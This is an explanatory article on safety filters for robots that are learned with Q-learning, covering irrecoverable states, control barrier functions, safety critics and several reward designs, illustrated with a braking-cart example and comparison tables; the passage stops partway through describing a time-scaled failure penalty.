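# Safety filters for robots learned with Q-learning: how they are trained, how they reject unsafe actions, and how they compare with hand-designed limits

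## What a safety filter does, and why some robot states cannot be undone

A safety filter is a layer of software between a robot's controller and its motors. Many times a second, the controller reads the robot's sensors and proposes an action, such as a wheel torque, a joint velocity or a heating current for an artificial muscle. The filter checks each action and, if it passes, sends it to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends a replacement, which in many designs comes from a fallback policy, a second controller designed only to keep the robot safe.

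The task policy, the controller that carries out the robot's job, may not account for safety at all. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on machine learning in control engineering, treats independence from the task policy as a defining feature of safety filters. The same filter can therefore supervise either a scripted sequence of movements or a neural network. It needs a way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and a growing number of filters learn this through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error from a numerical reward.

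### Failure, and the states that lead to it

The state of a robot is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next. For a cart on a rail, position and velocity are enough. The failure set contains every state that counts as damage, such as a collision, a fall or an over-bent actuator. Engineers often describe this set with a margin g(x), a number that measures how far state x is from failure and is negative inside the set.

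States outside the failure set are either safe or irrecoverable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car and a curb. At 80 km/h and one metre from the curb, the car has hit nothing, but no braking or steering can prevent the impact. This state is irrecoverable because every available sequence of actions ends in failure. A kilometre from the curb, the same car has many ways to avoid failure. It is in the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely. From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set, so a filter can keep a robot there at every step.

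Irrecoverable states have several names. *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) introduced the term "inevitable collision states" to robotics. Control theorists call the set of such states a backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines this as the states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time under the worst possible disturbance, whatever the control does. Because the definition includes disturbances, a drone beside a wall may be safe in still air but irrecoverable if the filter must allow for a gust.

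### A cart that must stop in time

Suppose a cart must stay within 2 m of the origin and can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². Sue and colleagues use a system with these limits as their simplest test. From speed v, full braking stops the cart in v²/4 metres, so at 2 m/s it needs 1 m. If it is 0.9 m to the right of the origin and moving outwards at that speed, it can stop at 1.9 m. At 1.2 m and the same speed, it would need until 2.2 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid crossing the limit, although it is still 0.8 m away. Under full braking, it crosses about half a second later at roughly 0.9 m/s.

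A filter that uses only the present distance cannot separate these cases. If it brakes whenever the cart comes within 0.5 m of the limit, a cart moving at 2 m/s will not stop in time. A 1 m zone is just enough at 2 m/s, but a cart at 3 m/s needs 2.25 m to stop, and one at 0.5 m/s needs only about 6 cm, so the filter would brake it unnecessarily. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows for the same type of system that the irrecoverable region grows with the square of the speed while the obstacle stays the same size. For more complicated machines, the region's shape can be surprising. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves and may be able to fly for a long time but have no way to avoid eventually crashing.

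Safety also depends on the action, even within a single state. The cart at 0.9 m and 2 m/s is in the safe set, but its next tenth of a second decides whether it remains there:

| Action for the next 0.1 s | New position (m) | New speed (m/s) | Stopping point under full braking afterwards (m) | Room left before the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.110 | 2.2 | 2.320 | −0.320 |
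| Coast | 1.100 | 2.0 | 2.100 | −0.100 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 1.095 | 1.9 | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.090 | 1.8 | 1.900 | 0.100 |

Coasting makes failure unavoidable, even though it leaves the cart 0.9 m from the limit. An ideal filter would reject coasting and accept braking at 1 m/s². Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call such a filter perfect. Its output keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set, whatever the task policy proposes, and it never alters an action that would have done so anyway.

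### Writing the limits by hand

Engineers have long protected robots with fixed limits, such as a maximum speed, a torque cap or a box that the arm may not leave. These are easy to inspect, but they have the weakness of the fixed braking zone. A more capable hand-written tool is the barrier function, a function h(x) that is at or above zero throughout a chosen set of states. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over from continuous time to controllers that act in steps, and applied it to a walking robot among moving obstacles. In its common form the filter admits an action only if

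h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

The condition limits how much of its remaining reserve the robot may use in one step. If h starts at or above zero and every action satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative, so the state stays in the set. A smaller α forces a slower approach to the edge (*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). When the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter typically searches for the closest action that satisfies it.

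For the cart moving right, the room left after full braking is a suitable barrier function: h = 2 − x − v²/4, with x as the position and v as the speed. At 0.9 m and 2 m/s, h is 0.1. With α = 1, h only has to stay at or above zero, so braking at about 1 m/s² is enough. With α = 0.5, h has to stay at or above 0.05, which requires braking at about 1.5 m/s².

Choosing h is the hard part. A valid barrier function must guarantee that an acceptable action exists at every state in its set, and plain distance, h = 2 − x, doesn't meet this requirement. For the lost cart at 1.2 m, h is 0.8, and with α = 0.3 the next value must be at least 0.56. Coasting for a tenth of a second gives 0.60, so the filter approves it, but the cart eventually reaches states where even full braking breaks the condition.

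Choosing h and checking it at run time both require a model of the dynamics, the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action. The term v²/4 is the stopping distance for a braking deceleration of 2 m/s². If a wet floor halves that deceleration, the stopping distance at 2 m/s doubles to 2 m, and the filter will approve states from which the cart cannot stop in time. At run time, the filter computes h(next) as h(f(x, u)), so it must predict the result of action u before the robot takes it. Predictive safety filters, which plan a short backup trajectory at every step, also need f.

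For a cart, f can be written in one line. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence* that for nonlinear machines, each barrier function needs its own analysis. Sue and colleagues built a silicone limb that bends when metal coils inside it are heated. The coils cool only passively, and the team judged it intractable to derive a formula that predicts the limb's movement from the heating signal. Such difficulties are the main reason for learning a filter. Another reason is that damage is often easier to recognize than to rule out in advance. A sensor can detect that a robot has fallen, but few engineers could write down every combination of joint angles and speeds that will lead to a fall.

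### Learning the judgement with Q-learning

Q-learning builds a score for actions from experience. At each step the robot is in state x, takes action u, receives a reward r and arrives in state x′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k. The Q-function Q(x, u) estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the robot takes u now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards what it has just observed:

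Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + η [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

The maximum runs over all actions u′ available in x′, and the learning rate η sets how far each observation shifts the estimate. The value of a state is the score of its best available action, V(x) = max Q(x, u). The update formula does not contain f because the robot or a simulator supplies x′. A simulator also contains a model, but the algorithm only has to run it, and nobody has to derive a valid h from its equations.

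Suppose the reward is −1 on the step that takes the cart over the limit, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The first crossings lower the scores of the actions immediately before them. Later updates carry the penalty back one step at a time, but only through states where every action leads to a crossing, because the maximum in the update selects an action that avoids the crossing if there is one. At 0.9 m and 2 m/s, the cart can still brake in time, so the state's value is 0. At 1.2 m and the same speed, no action can prevent a crossing. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the cart can at best delay it until the sixth step, which gives a value of −0.99⁵, or about −0.95. Q-learning can therefore identify irrecoverable states without a stopping-distance formula. Practical filters use more elaborate rewards, but they rely on the same backward spread of information.

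A table of scores works only for small problems. Deep Q-learning (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that scores each action on a finite list, and trains the network on stored past steps. Continuous actions such as torques cannot be listed, so soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a second network to propose high-scoring actions. SAC also rewards this second network for keeping some randomness, so that it continues to explore.

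When the reward concerns only safety, Q-learning produces a safety Q-function, also called a safety critic. The filter rejects a proposed action if the critic's score for it is below a threshold. (Some researchers reverse the sign, or train Q to predict the probability of failure, so that high scores mean danger.) A barrier condition guarantees safety as long as the model and h are right, but a learned filter has no such guarantee because its neural network only approximates the true Q-function. *FAITH* (2026), a method that needs neither known dynamics nor a given barrier function, therefore describes its learned condition as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

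### Where learned filters came from

Learned filters combine two older lines of work. One is shielding, which comes from the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning. Its method uses a formal safety rule and a simplified, finite model of the environment to compute in advance which actions a learning agent may take. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the computation with a drone flying over a grid in the wind. The computation first marks the cells where the drone hits a building, then repeatedly marks every cell from which, whichever way the drone steers, the wind can push it into a marked cell. The unmarked cells are safe if the model includes everything that matters.

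The other line of work is reachability analysis in control theory, which runs a similar backward calculation on continuous motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how to start with a set of unsafe states, such as two aircraft within five miles of each other, and compute the larger set from which even the best control cannot guarantee avoiding them. The standard method solves an equation on a grid over all the state variables, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 points, and a machine with twelve variables needs 10²⁴. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed that Q-learning can approximate the same safe sets by solving a discounted version of the problem. The paper checked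 the results against exact and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a safety critic to predict the probability of future failure and blocked actions whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. The critic first learned in an environment where failures were tolerable, then constrained the robot as it learned new tasks. Recovery RL (2021) added a separate recovery policy to take over in dangerous situations. Many later filters share this combination of critic, task policy and fallback policy.

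### How filtering differs from training a policy to be careful

An alternative to using a filter is to train a single policy to both pursue the task and avoid damage. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the task reward after each failure. A more formal way is to use a constrained Markov decision process, which assigns a cost to failures and requires the expected total cost to stay within a limit. Either way, safety depends on what the policy has learned, and nothing checks individual actions at run time.

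A budget on an average also allows occasional failures. If each fall counts as 1 and the budget is an average of 0.01 per run, a policy that falls once in a hundred runs complies. Oh and colleagues consider this unacceptable where a single failure would be catastrophic, and require the probability of failure to be zero. Wu and colleagues note that a policy that met its budget against the opponents it trained with may exceed it against a new one.

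Wu and colleagues tested the two approaches in a touchdown game between four-legged robots, in which a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their policies, which trained and played with a learned filter, had a higher win rate in simulation than eight alternatives from safe reinforcement learning. On hardware against a human opponent, a policy trained under a cost budget collided with the person, and one whose training episodes ended at each failure ran off the field while turning. Because the filter was also present during training, the result is weaker evidence for adding one to a finished policy. A task policy trained without the filter may keep proposing the same forbidden action, making the robot jerk back and forth as the filter repeatedly corrects it.

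Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not reduce performance, although many researchers have assumed that it must. If a policy learns to act optimally with a perfect filter in place and keeps that filter at run time, it performs as well in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts in the safe set. A filter that is too cautious blocks useful actions and can lower the best achievable performance, while one that is too permissive allows some actions that lead to failure.

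## Reward signals that teach a Q-function to foresee failure

The reward signal used to train a learned filter's critic largely determines whether the filter is too cautious or too permissive. The simplest signal marks only failures. Other designs use the margin g(x), which is also informative in states where nothing has gone wrong yet, or reward the robot for each step without failure. The choice determines what a Q-value means, where the threshold should be, and which dangerous actions the filter is likely to miss.

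### A signal that marks only failure

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, uses an indicator I(x), which is 1 if state x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Its critic learns from the equation

Q(x, u) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) γ E[Q(x′, u′)].

E stands for the average over the next states x′ that may follow and the next actions u′ that the robot's policy may choose. In a failure state the score is 1. In any other state it is γ times the average score one step later. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same equation. High scores mean danger here, so the filter rejects an action if its score is above a limit ε. (Some designs give a penalty for failure instead, either fixed or scaled by time.)

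This signal is easy to supply because it needs only a damage detector, but the score is harder to interpret. With γ = 1, it would be the probability that the robot ever fails, since each run ends at its first failure. With a smaller γ, later failures count for less, so the score depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it comes. If γ is 0.9, a score of 0.28 can mean a 31% chance of failing on the next step or certain failure 12 steps away, and a filter with a limit of 0.3 would accept the action in either case.

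For example, suppose the cart that must stay within 2 m of the origin is 1.93 m from the limit and moving towards it at 2.6 m/s. Full braking stops it in 1.69 m, so it is still safe. If it coasts for a tenth of a second, it has only 1.67 m left and can no longer stop in time, although full braking delays the crossing until the twelfth step after that. Coasting therefore scores 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, and the filter allows it because the score is below the threshold of 0.3. By the time the score rises above 0.3, no action can keep the cart within the limit.

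The settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for their tasks give even less warning. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3, so the predicted risk of an inevitable failure exceeds the limit only when the failure is at most five steps away. In a simulated maze, where γ was 0.5 and ε was 0.15, the horizon is two steps. These short horizons can work if the robot can stop quickly, but a heavy or fast machine would need more warning. In the navigation task, the commands set the robot's velocity almost directly, so it has little momentum to carry it into a wall.

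Raising γ gives that warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic for several values of γ and found that the danger scores began to "bleed" into safe states when γ was too high. This is probably because the equation averages over what the robot's own policy does next. An imperfect policy has many chances to fail over a long horizon, and all of them raise the danger score of the present action.

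Srinivasan and colleagues describe a related problem with old training data. If the data include runs by an early, nearly random policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions follow it. They therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions. Its score then estimates the risk of taking an action and following the filtered policy afterward. It doesn't show whether a better policy could have avoided the failure.

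The limit ε also needs tuning. In Srinivasan and colleagues' simulated navigation task with noisy movements, the robot took a long detour around two lava pits with ε = 0.05 and went straight between them with ε = 0.2. The limit controls how much risk the robot takes, but because γ is below 1, a limit of 0.2 doesn't cap the true probability of failure at 20%. The team tunes ε and γ in the practice environment because experimenting with them during the real task would be unsafe. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares an SQRL critic with the exact answer for a double integrator, the same type of system as the cart. The critic captured most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the limit.

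### A critic with only two answers

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount altogether. Their critic b gives 0 for a safe action and 1 for an unsafe one:

b(x, u) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) min b(x′, u′).

The minimum runs over all actions in the next state, so an action is unsafe if the robot has already failed or if every action it could take next is unsafe. An unavoidable failure 12 steps away scores 1, the same as one on the next step, so the threshold can stay at ½.

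Without a discount, however, the equation has more than one solution. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies it, but the filter would then reject every action. Now suppose a robot may start in either of two rooms with no door between them. A critic that is correct in one room and outputs 1 throughout the other also satisfies the equation, because no action leads from one room to the other. Castellano and colleagues proved that every solution except the one that marks everything unsafe describes a set of states in which the robot can stay safe forever. An exact solution can thus be too cautious, but it never marks an irrecoverable state as safe.

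To avoid the useless solution, their algorithm starts with examples that an engineer knows to be safe, such as a pendulum near its upright balance point. It then repeats three steps:

1. The robot collects new runs, choosing at random among the actions that the critic currently accepts.
2. The algorithm applies the right-hand side of the equation to the recorded steps and adds those that come out unsafe to the training set.
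3. The network trains until it reproduces every label. Since its answers may have changed some labels, the algorithm computes them again and continues until they agree.

The proof makes two restrictive assumptions: that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the robot chooses from a finite list of actions. If the robot were subject to random disturbances, even a tiny chance of failure would count as 1, so a drone in gusty wind might have no acceptable action left.

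### Scoring the worst margin still to come

A failure indicator gives the critic nothing to learn from until the robot has failed. The margin g(x) provides a number in every state. It usually comes from a formula, though it can also come from labelled examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use one for a humanoid robot that must not fall. In the sign convention where negative means failure, it is the smaller of two numbers:

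- (height of the robot's base − 0.2 m) / 0.45 m
- 1 − tilt / 45°

A robot standing upright at its normal height of 0.65 m has a margin of 1. The margin reaches zero when the base sinks to 0.2 m or tilts by 45°.

A critic built on margins doesn't add up rewards. It predicts the smallest margin that the robot will meet from now on if it acts as well as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for the value of a state:

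V(x) = min{ g(x), max V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one after the best available action. The corresponding equation for actions is

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max Q(x′, u′) }.

For the cart, the natural margin is its distance from the limit, g = 2 − |x|. At 0.9 m and 2 m/s, an action's Q-value is the distance left before the limit if the cart brakes fully afterwards: 0.1 for full braking, −0.1 for coasting and −0.32 for accelerating. The natural threshold is zero, because a negative value means the cart will pass the limit. Unlike a binary answer, the value also shows how close a safe action comes to failure and how bad an unavoidable failure will be.

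This equation is hard to learn from because, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, its update is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. The ordinary Q-learning update is a contraction because it multiplies every future score by γ. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 and its only action is to stay where it is. The margin equation then becomes V = min{1, V}, which is true for the correct value, V = 1, but also for any lower value, so a network that starts at −5 will never be corrected.

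The solution of Fisac and colleagues was to mix in a little of the present margin at every step:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max V(x′) }.

This equation can be read as ending the run at each step with probability 1 − γ and taking the present margin as the final score. For the motionless robot, an update with γ = 0.9 turns −5 into −4.4, the next update brings it closer to 1, and 1 is now the only solution. *FAITH* uses this equation, with a second network that proposes the safest action.

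### How the discount hides a failure

The discounted equation has one solution, but it only approximates the worst future margin. If a robot is bound to pass through states with margins 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.2, and then stay at −0.2, the true value of all four states is −0.2, because failure is certain from the start. With γ = 0.9, working backwards gives the third state a discounted value of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13. The second state's value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.13), or about −0.02, and the first state's is about +0.08.

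| State | Margin | True value | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.2 | +0.08 | −0.17 |
| Second | 1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Fourth | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of zero, the filter accepts the first state although the robot is certain to fail. With γ = 0.99, the filter rejects that state, but it can make the same error when failure is more steps away. For example, if the margin stays at 1 for 19 steps before dropping to −0.2, the first state has a positive score and the filter accepts it. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second covers those 19 steps in less than 0.4 seconds.

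Discounting most easily hides slight failures. The cart at 2.6 m/s and 1.67 m from the limit will overshoot by 2 cm under full braking, so its true value is −0.02. With γ = 0.99, the discounted equation gives about +0.06, because the large margins before the cart reaches the limit outweigh the small overshoot at the end. The sign is correct only when γ is closer to 1. For example, γ = 0.999 gives about −0.01.

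Discounting can only make a state look safer, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst one still to come. Many training schemes therefore raise γ towards 1 as learning proceeds, which brings the solution closer to the true value but weakens the contraction. Another remedy is to raise the threshold above zero. The right amount depends on how far away the failure is and how far the margin falls below zero, so a threshold high enough for the worst case also rejects safe actions that pass close to the limit.

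Castellano and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. They compared their binary critic with a discounted margin critic at several thresholds, with the robot choosing at random among the actions that each critic accepted. The binary critic kept almost every run safe. The margin critic did so only at its strictest thresholds, which left the robot fewer actions to choose from.

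The discount can explain little of this gap. With γ at 0.9999, it shifts only about 2% of the weight away from the worst margin over a run of 200 steps. Errors in the trained network are a more likely cause, and they would remain even if the equation were exact. The pendulum is also a very small problem, with only five possible torques.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) addresses the same difficulty differently. It criticizes earlier discounted equations for gaining a contraction by changing what the value means, and proposes an update meant to preserve the correct boundary between safe and irrecoverable states. In numerical experiments, the boundary closely matched the one from a standard reachability solver.

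### Looking many steps ahead

One-step updates are also slow. If a fall happens 100 steps after the mistake that caused it, the information has to travel back through 100 successive estimates, each of which may be wrong. Chen and colleagues replace the one-step target with one that looks a random number of steps ahead. Their method, λ-Reachability, uses recorded runs and works as follows:

1. Starting from a recorded state, the algorithm draws a number of steps n. After each step it continues with probability λ, so the average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
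2. It finds the smallest margin that the robot actually met during those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also looks up the network's current estimate for the state at the end of the stretch and takes the smaller of the two numbers. Otherwise it ignores that estimate.
4. It moves the value of the starting state towards the result.

The third step makes the update a contraction. An old estimate enters the target only some of the time, so on average its error is multiplied by at most E[δⁿ]. For λ = δ = 0.99 this factor is about 0.5, so a full round of updates cuts the largest error by about half or more. The discounted equation with γ = 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1%.

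In the discounted equation, γ must be below 1 for stability but close to 1 for accuracy. λ-Reachability uses a separate parameter for each requirement. The solution approaches the true worst margin as λ approaches 1, while any δ below 1 preserves the contraction. In the four-state chain, λ = δ = 0.99 gives the first state a value of about −0.199, much closer to the true −0.2 than the discounted equation's −0.17.

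The starting estimates still matter because the minimum keeps an estimate that is too low and passes it back to earlier states. Chen and colleagues therefore initialize the network to rate every state as very safe, and failures in the data then lower the values.

They tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 joints. The robot walked on flat ground, on rough terrain, and on flat ground while balls flew at it. For each task, they trained a walking policy, then recorded runs with disturbances and trained networks to predict the worst future margin. They mainly compared the method with the discounted equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. They also trained a network directly on the worst margin in each complete recording, which gives close to the best achievable result.

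In the table below, the first number in each cell is how early the first warning came, as a share of the time from the start of the run to the failure. The second is the share of states leading to failure that the network wrongly rated as safe.

| Method | Flat ground | Rough terrain | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | 100% / 0.2% | 98% / 6.5% | 99% / 6.1% |
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.5 | 57% / 32% | 52% / 45% | 45% / 48% |
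| λ-Reachability, λ = 0 (one step) | 26% / 47% | 22% / 60% | 24% / 60% |
| Discounted equation | 22% / 49% | 22% / 60% | 23% / 60% |
| Direct training on complete runs | 100% / 0.1% | 99% / 2.7% | 100% / 2.1% |

With λ = 0, the method looks only one step ahead and performs only slightly better than the discounted equation. Most of the improvement therefore comes from looking further ahead, not from the different way of guaranteeing a contraction. The networks trained for only 2,000 steps in simulation, which favours whichever method spreads information fastest, so the discounted critic might have narrowed the gap with more training. Even the best version missed about one in sixteen dangerous states in the two harder tasks, and on a real humanoid a long horizon was not always best.

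A larger obstacle to using this value in a filter is that it predicts whether one fixed walking policy will fail, whereas training a fallback policy requires a value that predicts whether any sequence of actions could still prevent the failure. Such a value is hard to learn from old recordings with a multi-step target. If the robot made a good move and then blundered 30 steps later, the smallest recorded margin counts against the good move as well. The one-step equation avoids this because it uses the value of the best next action at every step. Chen and colleagues suggest building their target into methods that also train a policy, such as soft actor-critic, but they did not derive a controller from it.

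### Rewarding every step without a failure

A filter can also learn from a reward for staying safe. ResSafe, a method first developed for humanoids, adds a correction to the task policy's action and trains a network to choose it. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, adapted it to a robot hand that must turn and move objects without dropping them. The original reward for each step is

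r = 1 − λ‖δ‖².

Here δ is the list of corrections, one for each joint, ‖δ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets how heavily they are penalized. (Both symbols are unrelated to λ-Reachability.) The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, minus the penalty for interfering with the task. The Bellman equation is the ordinary one, r plus γ times the next value. Failure ends the run, so the value after it is zero.

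Chuang and colleagues trained the filter with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy directly and estimates state values instead of a Q-function. In both cases, the value is the discounted number of steps the robot will survive, minus the penalty for corrections.

With γ = 0.99, a robot that survives forever without any correction scores 100. A score of 50 may belong to a robot that receives no corrections and fails after 69 steps, or to one that survives forever but loses half of its reward to corrections. No threshold on this score can therefore separate safe states from irrecoverable ones. ResSafe doesn't need a threshold, because it never accepts or rejects an action. It adds a correction at every step and learns to keep it close to zero when the task policy is doing well.

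The original reward can become negative, which can teach the filter to fail quickly. Suppose the hand has 16 joints, each needs a correction of 0.5, and λ is 1. Then ‖δ‖² is 4 and the reward is −3. Holding the object for 100 such steps gives a discounted total of about −190. Dropping it immediately ends the run with a total of 0, so training favours dropping the object.

If the rescue takes only ten steps and a long stretch without corrections follows, the total is about +62, so saving the object is worthwhile. Early in training, however, the network has seldom reached such a stretch, and its corrections may still be large and random. It may learn to end the run before it learns that a rescue is worthwhile. The original ResSafe counters this with a large penalty for ending a run, which adds another number to tune.

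Chuang and colleagues instead changed the reward so that it always stays above 0 and never exceeds 1:

r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/n).

Dividing by the number of joints n keeps the meaning of the weight w the same across robots. With corrections of 0.5 on every joint and w = 0.5, the reward is 0.89 instead of −3. Every further step now adds to the total reward, so failing immediately is never the best outcome.

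Failing can still score higher than surviving if the failure is distant enough. With w = 2 and the same corrections, each step earns 0.67. If survival required such corrections at every step and γ were 0.99, the robot would score higher by making no corrections and failing after 110 steps. Corrections are much smaller in practice. In one simulated test with w = 0.5, they averaged about 15% of the action limit and reduced the reward by only about 1%.

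Chuang and colleagues drew the weight w at random between 0 and 2 for each training run and gave it to the network as an input, so an operator can change it after training. A low w allows stronger corrections, which generally prevent more drops but also reduce the number of target positions the hand reaches.

When the team penalized the absolute values of the corrections instead of their squares, the hand reached only 22% of its goals with a rubber duck, down from 80%. One possible reason is that squaring penalizes small corrections very little and large ones relatively heavily, so the filter disturbs the task less.

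They also compared this filter with filters based on the discounted margin equation, again in simulation with the duck. Without a filter, the hand reached 92% of its goals and dropped the duck in 9% of attempts. With the survival-reward filter, it dropped the duck in 4.5% of attempts and still reached 91% of its goals. With a margin-based filter that had a similar drop rate (4.8%), it reached 82%.

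This lead may be partly due to selection. For each object, the team kept the best of three trained filters, judged by goals reached, whereas the 80% in the penalty test is an average over three. The margin-based filters also used a different training algorithm and searched for a safe action at run time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The table lists what each signal gives a filter to work with.

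| Signal | Meaning of Q, or of V where the method has no Q | Natural threshold | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator with a discount | Probability of failure under the robot's own policy, with later failures counting less | None if γ is below 1; engineers tune the limit ε | A certain failure scores low if it is far away |
| Binary indicator without a discount | 1 if failure is unavoidable, 0 otherwise | ½ | Can mark safe states as unsafe; leaves no room for random disturbances |
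| Worst future margin with a discount | Smallest margin the robot can still guarantee, mixed with earlier margins | 0 | Irrecoverable states can score above 0, especially before a distant or slight failure |
| Worst future margin with λ-Reachability | Smallest margin that one fixed policy will meet | 0 | Judges that policy, not the best one available |
| Survival reward | Discounted number of steps survived, less the cost of corrections | None; the filter corrects actions instead of rejecting them | A late failure can score higher than a rescue that needs constant large corrections |

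## A Q-learning filter with a time-scaled failure penalty

The binary and margin-based critics have natural thresholds, but both need a modified Bellman equation. In a conference paper, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University kept the ordinary Q-learning equation and changed the reward, so standard algorithms such as DQN and SAC can train the critic. Safe states score above zero and irrecoverable states below it, which makes zero the natural threshold. Choudhary's master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots* (2025), adds details such as how to combine several safety limits.

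### How a fixed penalty fades

The most obvious additive reward gives the robot up to +1 for every safe step and one large penalty when it fails. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter this way inside a learned model of the robot. The reward is 1 for each step in which the robot is safe and the model is reliable. Otherwise the run ends with a penalty of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99.

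Discounting weakens this penalty when failure is far off. If a robot is bound to fail but can take k safe steps first, each worth 1, its score is

(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) − 100γ^k = 100(1 − 2γ^k).

The score is negative when failure is close, but it turns positive once γ^k drops below ½, which happens at k = 69. A state from which failure is unavoidable but at least 69 safe steps away therefore scores above zero, and a filter with a threshold of zero would accept the action that led there. At 50 decisions a second, 69 steps take 1.4 seconds.

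Eisele and colleagues set the border at a score other than zero. They proved that the score gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure under the filter's policy. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0 means the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps, and a score of 50 means it is at least about 138. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, used a simpler reward, 1 for a safe step and 0 for failure, to learn a filter for a cart that balances a pole. A robot that can survive forever scores 100, and one that can survive for k steps scores 100(1 − γ^k). Their threshold of 50 also corresponds to 69 steps, so it suits a machine that fails in fewer than 69 steps once it can no longer recover.

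A threshold high on the scale works only if every safe step earns the same amount. If the reward is instead larger in the middle of the safe set than near its edge, a safe robot that has to stay near the edge might earn 0.1 per step and score 10 in total. A doomed robot might earn 1 per step for 100 steps before it receives the penalty of 100. Its total is 27, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the safe robot.

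One remedy is a larger fixed penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a large enough penalty always exists if there is an upper limit on how long a robot can run once failure is unavoidable, and that any larger penalty also works. The required penalty grows roughly as 1/γ^k, where k is the longest possible delay before failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derived a similar condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its formula corresponds to a single penalty of about 11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 173 for 100 steps and 15,100 for 500 steps.

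Thomas and colleagues looked 10 steps ahead in all their experiments. Choudhary objects that such methods must assume a limit on the delay, which an engineer without a model of the robot may not know. Raising γ also helps. With γ = 0.999 and a penalty of −1,000, a doomed state's score turns positive only when failure is at least 693 steps away. But a higher γ slows convergence.

### The three-case reward

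Sue and colleagues let the penalty grow during the episode to cancel the discount. If the robot moves from state x to state x′ at step t, counted from the start of the episode, the reward is

- l(x) if neither state is in the failure set
- −1/(γ^t(1 − γ)) if x is outside the failure set and x′ is inside it
- −1 if both states are in the failure set.

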